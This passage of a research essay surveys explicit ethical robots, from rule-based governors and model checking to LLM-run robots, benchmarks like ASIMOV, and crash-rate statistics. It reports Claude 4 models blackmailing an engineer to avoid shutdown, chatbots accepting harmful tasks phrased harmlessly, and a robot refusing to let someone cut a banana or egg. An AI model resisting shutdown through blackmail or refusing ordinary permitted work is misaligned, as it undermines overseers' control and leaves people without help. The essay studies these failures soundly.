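With no proxy present, A avoided the hole every time. In the second trial, a proxy headed straight for the hole. A left its route and moved into the proxy's path, which triggered the proxy's own obstacle avoidance and made it turn aside. A then continued to its goal. A saved the proxy in every run, although the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

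The third trial had two proxies, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one proxy about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. That works out to three runs in which it saved both, 16 in which it saved only one, and 14 in which it saved neither. New Scientist, as quoted by Gizmodo, also counted 14 runs in which both fell in.

In one failure Winfield describes, A could easily have reached one proxy in time, but it "dithered" and both were lost. The engine decides afresh every half second and keeps no record of its last decision, so when the proxies were in almost equal danger it could switch between them. Most of the successes were luck, because tiny differences in starting time or position sometimes put one proxy in danger slightly earlier, and A went for that one.

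Winfield, Blum and Liu could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought the robot should choose whom to save on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That was perhaps too scrupulous, since saving either proxy is better than saving neither, and few people would object to a robot that finishes the rescue it has started. Starting afresh corrected A's predictions as it got closer to a proxy, which helped make the single rescues reliable. But it also caused the dithering and the failures when a second proxy appeared, a problem the second trial would not have revealed.

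The set-up also made A's job much easier than a real rescue. Cameras tracked reflective markers on every robot, so A didn't have to find them. The simulator ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi. Its model of the arena was fixed in advance, so A couldn't have responded to a new obstacle. In the simulator, each proxy kept going in a straight line, but a real pedestrian might stop, or might fail to swerve when a robot rolled into their path.

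A moral philosopher quoted by Winfield and colleagues accepted that the robot could attend to "one kind of moral consideration", the consequences of an action, but did not agree that it could choose the right action overall. Some consequences are also hard to simulate. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that simulation works for predicting collisions but not for judging risks to a person's free will. A simulator can estimate whether someone will fall into a hole, but it is much harder to see how it could measure how harassed a patient will feel after a fourth pill reminder.

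*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) found that the mechanisms an ethical robot uses to help people can also be used for harm.

### A governor for armed robots

Arkin's earlier ethical governor is also top-down, and it mainly blocks bad actions rather than finding good ones. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* as a separate module that checks an armed robot's plans before the robot carries them out.

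When a plan involves lethal force, the governor collects the available evidence, puts it into logical form and compares it with a list of prohibitions and obligations based on the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It vetoes the plan if it finds even one broken prohibition or unmet obligation. If the plan passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and firing position that is most likely to succeed while doing the least damage to anyone or anything else. If it intervenes, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can try again, and warns the operator of a possible violation.

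Suppose the planning software proposes firing at a vehicle parked beside a hospital. A rule against attacking hospitals can stop the shot only if something has already identified the building as a hospital. The research left that step out. Dennis and Fisher report that the designers called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" and that their test scenarios supplied the necessary information from the start. The tests could therefore show that the governor applied its rules correctly, but not that an armed robot would detect when a rule applied.

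Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive is even harder. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, knew of no governor that could do it, and Arkin himself left it to a human to judge how important the target was.

A veto suits a weapon better than a care robot. Wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing, but a care robot that does nothing may leave someone lying on the floor. The consequence engine is the better model for care because it can start a rescue that the controller never planned, though it also gives the designer more to get right.

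The governor's later version, for people with Parkinson's disease, does intervene. People with the disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so a carer may misread them, and the relationship can suffer. The robot listens to the conversation and, according to Winfield and colleagues, can detect how loudly the patient is speaking, when the patient gets up to leave, and when the other person asks the patient to take a medicine. It then responds with words or gestures, for example by warning that the patient reacted badly to the same medicine before. The researchers tried it in four scenarios, including one that involved yelling.

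Here the robot did some of the sensing itself, which is progress, but three cues are very few. A raised voice can mean that the speaker is angry or that the listener is hard of hearing.

Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he didn't know what the US Defense Department intended to do with the military version. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he said.

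### Learning a principle from cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned the learning method behind their pill-reminder robot into a general program. An ethicist enters cases from any field and says which of two actions is right in each. This is the bottom-up approach, although people still decide the right answers.

One set of cases concerns a car that can take control from its driver. For each action, the ethicist scores every duty involved. In one case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on a clear road. Taking control scores +1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver in charge scores −1 for the lane and +1 for autonomy. Subtracting the second action's scores from the first's gives +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, so the program learns that a gain of 2 for the lane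 can outweigh a loss of 2 for autonomy. In another case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist judges that the car shouldn't interfere.

The program begins with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other. The program then tightens the conditions until the principle covers all the ethicist's choices and none of their opposites. If the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must add another duty or a finer scale to explain the difference.

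The principle derived from six driving cases has five clauses. An action is preferable under one clause if it is better for staying in the lane, under another if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people, and under a third if it is better for keeping to the speed limit and doesn't make harm much more likely. The program can trace each clause to the cases behind it, which would help an inspector find out why the car had taken control.

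The six cases also leave gaps. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back towards the child. Under the lane clause, taking control is better, but under the harm clause, leaving the driver alone is better. The published principle therefore ranks each action above the other and doesn't determine what the car should do. Adding the swerve as a seventh case would fix this, and the Andersons expected more cases to refine the principle, but someone has to think of the case first. Learning from examples therefore doesn't remove the problem that Allen and colleagues raised about situations the designers haven't foreseen.

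The Andersons later connected GenEth to Nao robots, first in simulation and then physically. The robot compares actions such as charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer.

### Asking ethicists to check the answers

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an "ethical Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can think. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about pill reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. Agreement ranged from 75% for one ethicist to 100% for another, and a majority agreed with the program on every question.

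The ethicist who agreed every time worked on the project. Without that person's answers, the score is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. A bigger weakness is that the program had learned from the cases used in 17 of the 28 questions. Only 11 were new, so outside ethicists gave just 44 answers about new situations. These results are promising for a first attempt, but very thin support for a robot that would make such choices every day.

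The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. They may be right, but a care robot has to notice for itself that a patient is frightened or that a driver is heading for a hospital. The test doesn't measure this ability, because somebody has already identified those features in the questions.

Colin Allen and two colleagues had earlier proposed another version of the test, in which observers compare pairs of actions, one by a person and one by a machine. The machine passes if observers judge the person's action less moral more often than the machine's. They worried that this standard is too low, because people often behave badly and are less willing to tolerate harm from a machine than from a person.

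Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object to judging a machine only by its decisions. They would rather verify the reasoning behind those decisions, and Winfield and colleagues strongly agree.

### What a proof covers

Several of the researchers who have tried to build and test ethical robots worked at the University of Liverpool. They used model checking, the method used to find the clash between the fire rule and the fall rule in the ALMI care robot.

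In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the method to machines that sometimes have to break a rule. Their system, Ethan, controls an unmanned aircraft in an emergency. Planning software suggests several plans, each labelled with the principles it would break, such as "do not collide with people" or "obey the rules of the air". Ethan ranks the principles by importance and chooses the least bad plan. The researchers proved that it breaks a principle only when all the other available plans are worse. They had verified an earlier prototype in the same way in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

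The proof covers how the software chooses between actions, and assumes that each action has been labelled correctly. Charisi and colleagues note that the software relies on other parts of the system to identify which principles an action would break. If those parts wrongly classify a crowded beach as empty, Ethan may land the aircraft on the crowd even though the proof is correct. The proof also assumes that the aircraft behaves acceptably in normal flight and that people have ranked the principles properly.

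Dennis, Fisher and Winfield did the same for the consequence engine. They rebuilt it in a form that a model checker could examine and placed it in a five-by-five grid with one robot, two humans and a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, it never came to believe that the human had fallen into the hole. A belief here is just an entry in the program's memory. The checker couldn't prove that humans never fell in, because in some runs they did. A second program calculated that one human never fell in and the other fell in with a probability of about 72%, because the robot could detect the danger only after the humans had started moving, and by then the hole was between them.

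The grid is far too crude to draw conclusions about real robots from the 72% figure. But it does show that a correct proof about a robot's decisions does not rule out a terrible result for a person. The robot followed its rule whenever it could, but it was usually in the wrong place to act.

The researchers also checked the engine on its own, without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any mix of four bad outcomes, and the checker went through all 65,536 combinations. It proved that the engine chooses an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. 33 runs in an arena could not have proved this. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the simulator's predictions are accurate.

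Nallur found that a small typing error in the scores these systems use could reverse a robot's priorities while the program still ran normally. Proof by model checking could catch such an error in a new version of the software before it reached any robots, as long as someone had written down the right priorities to check against.

### Outside the laboratory

A trial shows what a robot did, ethicists can say whether a decision was right, and a proof covers cases that no one has tried. No robot discussed here has passed all three, and Nallur found no agreement on how to validate an ethical machine. Many researchers check that their system resolves a standard dilemma in the expected way, but a robot that passes this check can still pester a patient. Nallur saw no alternative to careful and expensive experiments, and thought that researchers might make more progress by working out the ethics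 of one domain at a time.

When Winfield reviewed the field in July 2025, ethical robots had not left the laboratory. Recent work has continued to develop the methods. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), for example, checks models of ethical decision making with Petri nets, diagrams that track how a system moves from one state to another. Neither this work nor the ALMI prototype shows how an explicitly ethical robot treats people over months of ordinary use, which a hospital manager would want to know.

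Writing the decision rule is now quick. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield produced their whole prototype in less than a week. It takes longer to work out how a robot can tell what is going on and predict how people will react, and to agree on what it should do in response. Dennis and Fisher thought researchers had barely explored how a robot can tell what is going on. They thought it would need several ways of gathering evidence, because a method that detects a risk of injury may not detect a loss of privacy.

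One proposed example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes. People may smoke in their own homes, so the robot shouldn't take the cigarettes away, but it might reasonably check once that the owner knows the risks and then not bring up smoking again. The rule is easy to write, and a model checker could verify it. But to follow it, the robot would also have to recognise a cigarette, understand the owner's answer and remember it the next day.

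## Do robots run by language models bring the problem forward?

The ethical robots of the 2010s couldn't recognise a cigarette or understand what a smoker said about it. Models trained on huge amounts of text and images can do much of this, and robot makers have begun to use them to control robots. A developer can also give such a robot its ethical rules in ordinary English. These changes remove two of the obstacles that kept ethical robots in the laboratory, but they don't make the robots' behaviour any easier to check.

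### From instruction to movement

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. One reasons about the scene and plans. The company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes such a model, which takes in text, images, video and sound but produces only text. The other is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one that runs on local hardware instead of in a distant data centre. More conventional software handles physical safety, such as avoiding collisions.

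Suppose a parent points at a mug of coffee and tells the robot to give it to Sam. The planning model has to recognise that the coffee is steaming and that Sam is two years old. If it does, it can suggest letting the coffee cool. Otherwise, it writes a plan to pick up the mug, take it to Sam and hold it out, and the second model turns each step into movement. The collision software won't prevent this, because the robot never bumps into anyone. Even with a good plan, the robot may spill the coffee on Sam.

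An older method, SayCan, makes the choice between actions easier to follow. The robot has a fixed list of actions, each with a short description. For each one, the program multiplies two probabilities and picks the action with the highest result:

P(action is useful, given the instruction) × P(robot can complete it, given its situation)

The language model supplies the first number, which is the probability that the action's description would come next in a text that begins with the instruction. The second number is an estimate of the robot's ability. As an example with invented figures, suppose an old woman tells her robot that she feels dizzy.

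| Action | Useful | Can complete | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a glass of water | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Call the nurse | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The robot calls the nurse. If engineers then fit a better hand, raising the robot's chance of delivering the water to 0.90, the first product becomes 0.45 and the robot brings water instead of calling for help. This happens without anyone changing its ethics. Any ethical judgement is hidden in the "useful" column, mixed with everything else the model has learned about what people tend to write.

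The Andersons' pill-reminder robot, by contrast, kept separate figures for harm, benefit and the patient's autonomy, which an inspector could read. Programming a robot that way is slow. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) recalls that in 2009 roboticists dismissed building in Asimov's laws because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" A developer can now paste the laws into a language model's prompt.

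A language model can also respond to situations that its designers never listed, which is what Allen and colleagues wanted from ethical subroutines. But this flexibility makes it much harder to prove anything about the language model. A model checker could work through every case for Winfield's consequence engine because there were few actions and outcomes to combine, whereas a language model accepts any sentence and any picture.

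### Harmful tasks in harmless words

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots to rate how difficult 31 harmful tasks would be for a robot, including theft, blackmail and poisoning. They told the chatbots that a language model would control a robot with arms, receive accurate descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw, and talk to people. In a second version, they also asked the chatbots to rate whether the tasks were acceptable. They ran each version once, in text only, with no real or simulated robot.

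| Chatbot (December 2023) | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |
| Google Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |

The "acceptable" column is the better evidence, because a chatbot that calls blackmail feasible may be right. The results in the other column come from the version that didn't ask about acceptability. Azeem and colleagues counted answers that called harmful tasks feasible as failures because they wanted a robot to treat such tasks as outside its abilities. Asking about acceptability reduced wrong decisions from about a fifth to about an eighth across harmful and harmless tasks.

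The chatbots did worst when the wording hid the harm. All four rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. All four also accepted moving people's mobility aids into a corner without their permission. In text this looks like tidying up, but it would leave a wheelchair user unable to get out of the room.

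People who want a robot to do something wrong seldom name the offence, so the robot has to recognise it from details that can be ambiguous. In the blackmail task, the robot was to take someone a photo, tell them that everything would be safe if they put $200 in its hand, and come back. In an office that sounds like a threat, but the researchers point out that in an art gallery it could be a sale.

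In another part of the study, the researchers measured how two models, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B, would choose a robot's actions for people of different ages, genders, religions, nationalities, ethnicities and disabilities. They used the first half of the SayCan calculation and assumed the robot could do everything equally well. When choosing someone to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. It gave low rescue priority to people described as white or able-bodied. It also predicted, with at least 80% probability, that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but did not predict this for a "Romani" person, although both words can refer to the same people.

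A designer could prevent some of this by leaving personal descriptions out of the prompt. That is harder with a model that takes camera images as input, because the images show the person's appearance. The difference between the two words is also worrying for testing, because a robot could pass a test with one word and fail it with another that the tester never thought to try.

Azeem and colleagues treat a single failure as enough to make a robot unsafe for general use, as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in early tests. No general-purpose robot is likely to meet that standard soon, since people can always think of another instruction. The researchers suggest testing robots for particular settings instead. The scores are out of date, because all four chatbots are three years old and today's models are far more capable.

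### Rules written in English

The ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in March 2025, is much larger and includes pictures. For one part, the researchers took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, used a model to suggest a dangerous addition to each, such as a small child beside the robot, and added it with an image generator. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene. Another part uses reports of 338,265 injuries treated in US hospitals in 2023. The benchmark has nearly three million actions and instructions, but most are training material, and people labelled only 1,140 as desirable or undesirable. The researchers scored each model by how often its answers matched those labels.

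They also had Gemini write a rule to prevent each accident it had described, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. They combined these rules into "constitutions", lists that go at the start of a model's prompt. To improve a rule, a language model would look for a case the rule handled badly, amend the rule to cover that case, and repeat. Asimov's first law, for example, forbids injuring a human, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended law required the robot to minimise harm.

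The researchers tried 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran a stress test in which they reversed the model's sense of good and bad but told it to follow the written rules. A few of the results are below, and random guessing scores about 50%.

| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Agreement with people | Agreement in the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
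| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| A "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's best result, 84.3%, is the average of the two scores for the 128 rules. Without the stress test, those rules scored only about four points more than no rules. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the model with no rules had to classify instructions as undesirable or not, which is a vaguer test than whether they broke a rule. Most of the good judgement was evidently in the model already. Amending the constitutions improved several of them but made Asimov's laws worse.

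The long list mattered much more when the model's own values were unreliable, but it's the length of a short novel. The researchers want people to review and edit a constitution before using it, and few care homes would have time to check this one. A list this long would also slow the robot down, and Google's Hansen and Xu (2026) stress in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots must make decisions at the speed of the physical world.

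Even with the 128 rules, the model's answers differed from people's on about one question in eight. That doesn't mean a robot would get one decision in eight wrong, because the researchers deliberately collected dangerous situations, which are rare in ordinary life. People also disagree among themselves about some of the answers, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target.

In a live demonstration, the researchers connected a version of the model to a video call, where it watched a chopping board through a participant's camera. When told to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board, it identified the tool as a knife and approved cutting a banana. When the participant put a hand on the board instead, it objected, citing rule 29, which prohibited harming living things. But on another occasion it refused to let someone cut a banana, because rule 35 protected fragile items. It also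 refused to allow an egg to be cut because it classified the egg as alive. A hand-written program wouldn't make these mistakes unless somebody had mislabelled the banana or the egg, but it probably wouldn't have recognised the hand.

The researchers proposed a separate "safety brain" that would check each command against the constitution before it reached the robot's motors. It resembles Arkin's governor, but with rules in English instead of logic. They didn't build the whole system, and said their constitutions were for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees. People have already attacked commercial robots run by language models and made them behave dangerously, so written rules need a secure system around them.

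### Seeing danger and acting on it

A model could often answer some of the picture questions in the first ASIMOV benchmark from the words alone. For example, crushing rubbish while ignoring a nearby child is clearly a bad idea, with or without a photograph. The researchers therefore added 59 scenes in which the answer depended on the picture. One instruction was to place a finger "under this", which is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

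Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues went further with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark they describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It has three parts:

- written scenarios based on hospital injury reports
- images with limits that the robot must obey, such as how much it can lift
- generated videos in which a danger develops

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, summarises the results as three gaps. Models understood danger better in text than in video. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. Small models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones in data centres.

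The result for small models matters most for a robot working alone. A care robot that loses its internet connection at night may have to rely on its weakest model when nobody is available to help. A written constitution might supply some of the knowledge the small model lacks, but a long one would take longer to process.

Newer models have improved on safety. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), that generation's planning model was better than its predecessor at identifying risks, the consequences of actions and when to intervene. Training it to think about safety before answering also made it better at pointing to things in an image while obeying a safety limit. IT Brief UK reports that Google DeepMind calls the July 2026 planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. The newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained* describes a demonstration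 in which the model stops a humanoid when someone comes near and restarts it once they have gone. This is sensible in a warehouse, but a robot that helps people out of bed can't stop whenever someone is near.

Researchers have also begun to test a wider range of behaviour. *HomeSafe-Bench* (March 2026) tests whether vision-language models can spot unsafe actions by household robots. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 to test how a planning model manages safety and resolves uncertainty. According to the newsletter, this includes whether the model refuses to give the movement model an unsafe command and asks a human when it should.

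These are much closer to what a robot does at work than rating a list of tasks. But asking a human helps only if the human answers correctly, and the remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was wrong. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it evaluates the model under test conditions and doesn't establish what a particular robot is allowed to do in a particular place. For example, a robot might be allowed to hand out medicines on a hospital ward but not in a patient's home.

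### Whether good conduct carries over to a body

Nearly all these tests measure whether a model can recognise a bad action, but a model that recognises a bad action may still carry it out. Developers try to prevent this through alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as they intend. Most of this training uses text, so a robot maker needs to know whether the results still hold when the model controls a robot.

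The best evidence comes from software. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, and good conduct in conversation did not carry over well enough to the dilemmas, where the model was using software tools on its own.

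They then tried several ways to retrain Claude Sonnet 4, which behaved badly in 22% of test runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well. This set was also more likely to help in other situations because it was so unlike the test. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's written principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

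This is encouraging for the part of a robot that plans its actions. Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and a planning model may move an arm in much the same way as it uses any other software tool. If training on advice can improve how a model uses email, the same training might also improve how the model uses a gripper.

It is less encouraging for everything else the robot does. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test robots, and a model may give excellent advice about a patient who refuses food, yet fail to notice that the patient in front of it has turned her head away from the spoon. A movement model learns mainly which motions complete a task, and training about respecting refusals may not affect how hard it pushes.

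Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was also writing about software, not robots. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that most of the benefit depended on the quality of the training examples. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

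Lindsey also points out that developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Reading what a robot writes about safety before it moves is less useful to an inspector if the real decision happens elsewhere in the model.

Researchers could test directly whether a model's good conduct in conversation carries over to robots by giving one model the same dilemmas in text, in video and through a robot in a mock kitchen, before and after alignment training. Without a test like this, a robot maker that cites a model's good conduct in conversation is assuming that it carries over, even though good conduct has already failed once to carry over from conversation to software tools.

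### Whether written principles make an explicit ethical agent

A robot with a constitution in its prompt clearly represents ethical rules, since anyone can read them. To be an explicit ethical agent, it must also use them to choose its actions, and the stress test is the best evidence that it does. When its own sense of good and bad was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 33.6% of the time without rules and 80.9% with the 128 rules, so the written rules must have changed its answers. Winfield counted his own robot as an explicit ethical agent even though it had only a single rule about keeping a human safe, so it would be odd to exclude a robot with a constitution.

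There is a reasonable case against this view. In normal use the model judged nearly as well without rules, so most of its good conduct came from training, just as an implicit agent's good conduct comes from its design. The model may find a rule to cite only after reaching a judgment. The refused banana also suggests that it can quote a rule without understanding the rule's purpose. Moor wanted machines that act "from ethics", and he might have doubted that matching an instruction to a line of text was enough.

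On balance, a robot should count as an explicit agent if checking an action against written principles can change what it does. A robot that applies the principles badly still counts, and is probably the kind that most needs oversight. But a robot whose model learned from a document of principles and no longer consults it is better treated as implicit, until researchers can show that the model represents those principles internally and uses them to choose. Two robots could then behave identically and belong in different categories, though an inspector could read and change the rules of the explicit one.

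By this definition, researchers had already built explicit ethical agents with language models before Winfield said in July 2025 that there were no real-world ethical robots. Sermanet and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which a language model controlling a robot checked its plans against a hand-written constitution. Winfield's statement was fair, though, because he meant robots in ordinary use, and it may still be true in December 2026. Google DeepMind has given On-Device 2 only to selected testers, and a robot that stops when someone comes near doesn't need to consult ethical principles.

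He also predicted that there probably wouldn't be any explicit ethical agents "for some years", which now looks less likely. He thought they were rare partly because they were "very hard to build". Sermanet and colleagues call using a constitution "trivial", because a developer only has to put the text in front of a request. A company that already sells a robot run by a language model could make it an explicit ethical agent with a software update, and its customers might not notice.

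Language models therefore make the problem urgent sooner, at least for robots that reason about ethics, and the case that Winfield and colleagues made in 2019 for governing such robots later is now weaker. Winfield and colleagues wanted a panel to examine each robot's rules. A panel could read Asimov's three laws quickly, but it would still have to find out how the model interprets them.

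## How much evidence is needed, and how long does it take to gather?

To learn how a robot interprets its rules, people have to see what it does in many cases. How many they need depends on how rare failures have to be, and on whether observers can agree that one has happened. Road deaths are very rare but fairly easy to count, so they are a good place to start.

### Driving without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

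Suppose a car has a probability *r* of a fatal failure in any one mile. Its chance of covering *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be surprising from a car as dangerous as *r*, so testers can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. Solving for the distance gives

*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*

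With *r* at 1.09 per 100 million, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take them about 12.5 years.

This is the shortest test, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, the same confidence takes about 435 million miles, and after two deaths it takes about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just ruling out a high one, takes far longer. Testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at human drivers' death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that driverless cars were safe before they went on sale.

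### What the robotaxis have shown

The estimate holds for a hundred cars, but Waymo now has thousands. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's published safety data. Earlier in the year Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years. Waymo gathered this evidence on public streets while carrying paying passengers, so the public took part in the test.

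Even after passing 275 million miles, Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a statistically significant result for fatal crashes alone. The calculation also needs a rule about which deaths count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A tally based on cause might leave this death out, but Waymo's crash statistics include crashes regardless of fault. Counting it would raise the required distance by 160 million miles, or about nine months of driving.

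The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same five areas, leaving out freeways.

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

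Waymo raised the human figure in the first row to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment the figure would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers less driving, at 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common than among human drivers.

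The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, did its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over roughly 50 million miles. The difference was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but they show how much the size of the benefit depends on what people count. The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

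On this evidence, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But the evidence covers only past driving, and Waymo keeps changing the software. In *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, submitted as written evidence to the UK Parliament, Winfield (2016) pointed out that verification of a system that learns is no longer valid once the system has learned something new. A software update raises the same difficulty. If a regulator required 275 million clean miles from every new version, each version would need 16 months of testing with thousands of cars.

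Waymo therefore decides whether a version is ready by checking it against acceptance criteria, and uses the crash record after release to see whether those checks work. The August 2025 release that made cars drive past school buses presumably went through this process too.

Independent testers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, which they estimated was roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Testers can reject a bad system quickly this way, but approving a good one takes longer because its failures are rare and may happen in situations they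 didn't think to include.

### Counting wrong decisions

*Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports that a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin without causing a crash. The incident therefore can't appear in the injury statistics. A company could have the best crash record in the country while its cars regularly broke a law that protects children.

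The formula still works for this sort of failure if people count encounters instead of miles. To rule out cars illegally passing a stopped school bus more than once in 10,000 encounters, a regulator needs about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Waymo has said its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. At 3,000 a week, the test would take ten weeks, provided somebody checked the recording of every encounter.

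Testing how a care robot responds to a refused pill looks just as easy at first. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, a hospital would need 3,000 refusals without a mistake. If each of 100 robots met one refusal a week, that would take 30 weeks. These figures are invented, but they suggest that sample size isn't the main obstacle.

The main obstacle is deciding which responses were wrong. One of the ethicists who checked Anderson and Anderson's program disagreed with it a quarter of the time. If the people marking the hospital's trial disputed only 5% of the decisions, that would be 150 cases in a test that allows no failures. They could settle each one by majority vote, but the result would then measure how often the robot agreed with that particular panel, and another hospital might not accept it.

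More evidence is needed because the right choice depends on the situation, which is also why, as Charisi and colleagues observe, moral theories give ambiguous recommendations. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 refusals came from patients with dementia. Even if the robot handled all 60 well, the hospital could rule out only a failure rate above about 5% for those patients, compared with about 0.1% across all 3,000 refusals. Road statistics have a similar weakness, since Waymo's five areas get hardly any snow. But a death counts as a harm in any weather, while the same reminder may help one patient and amount to bullying for another.

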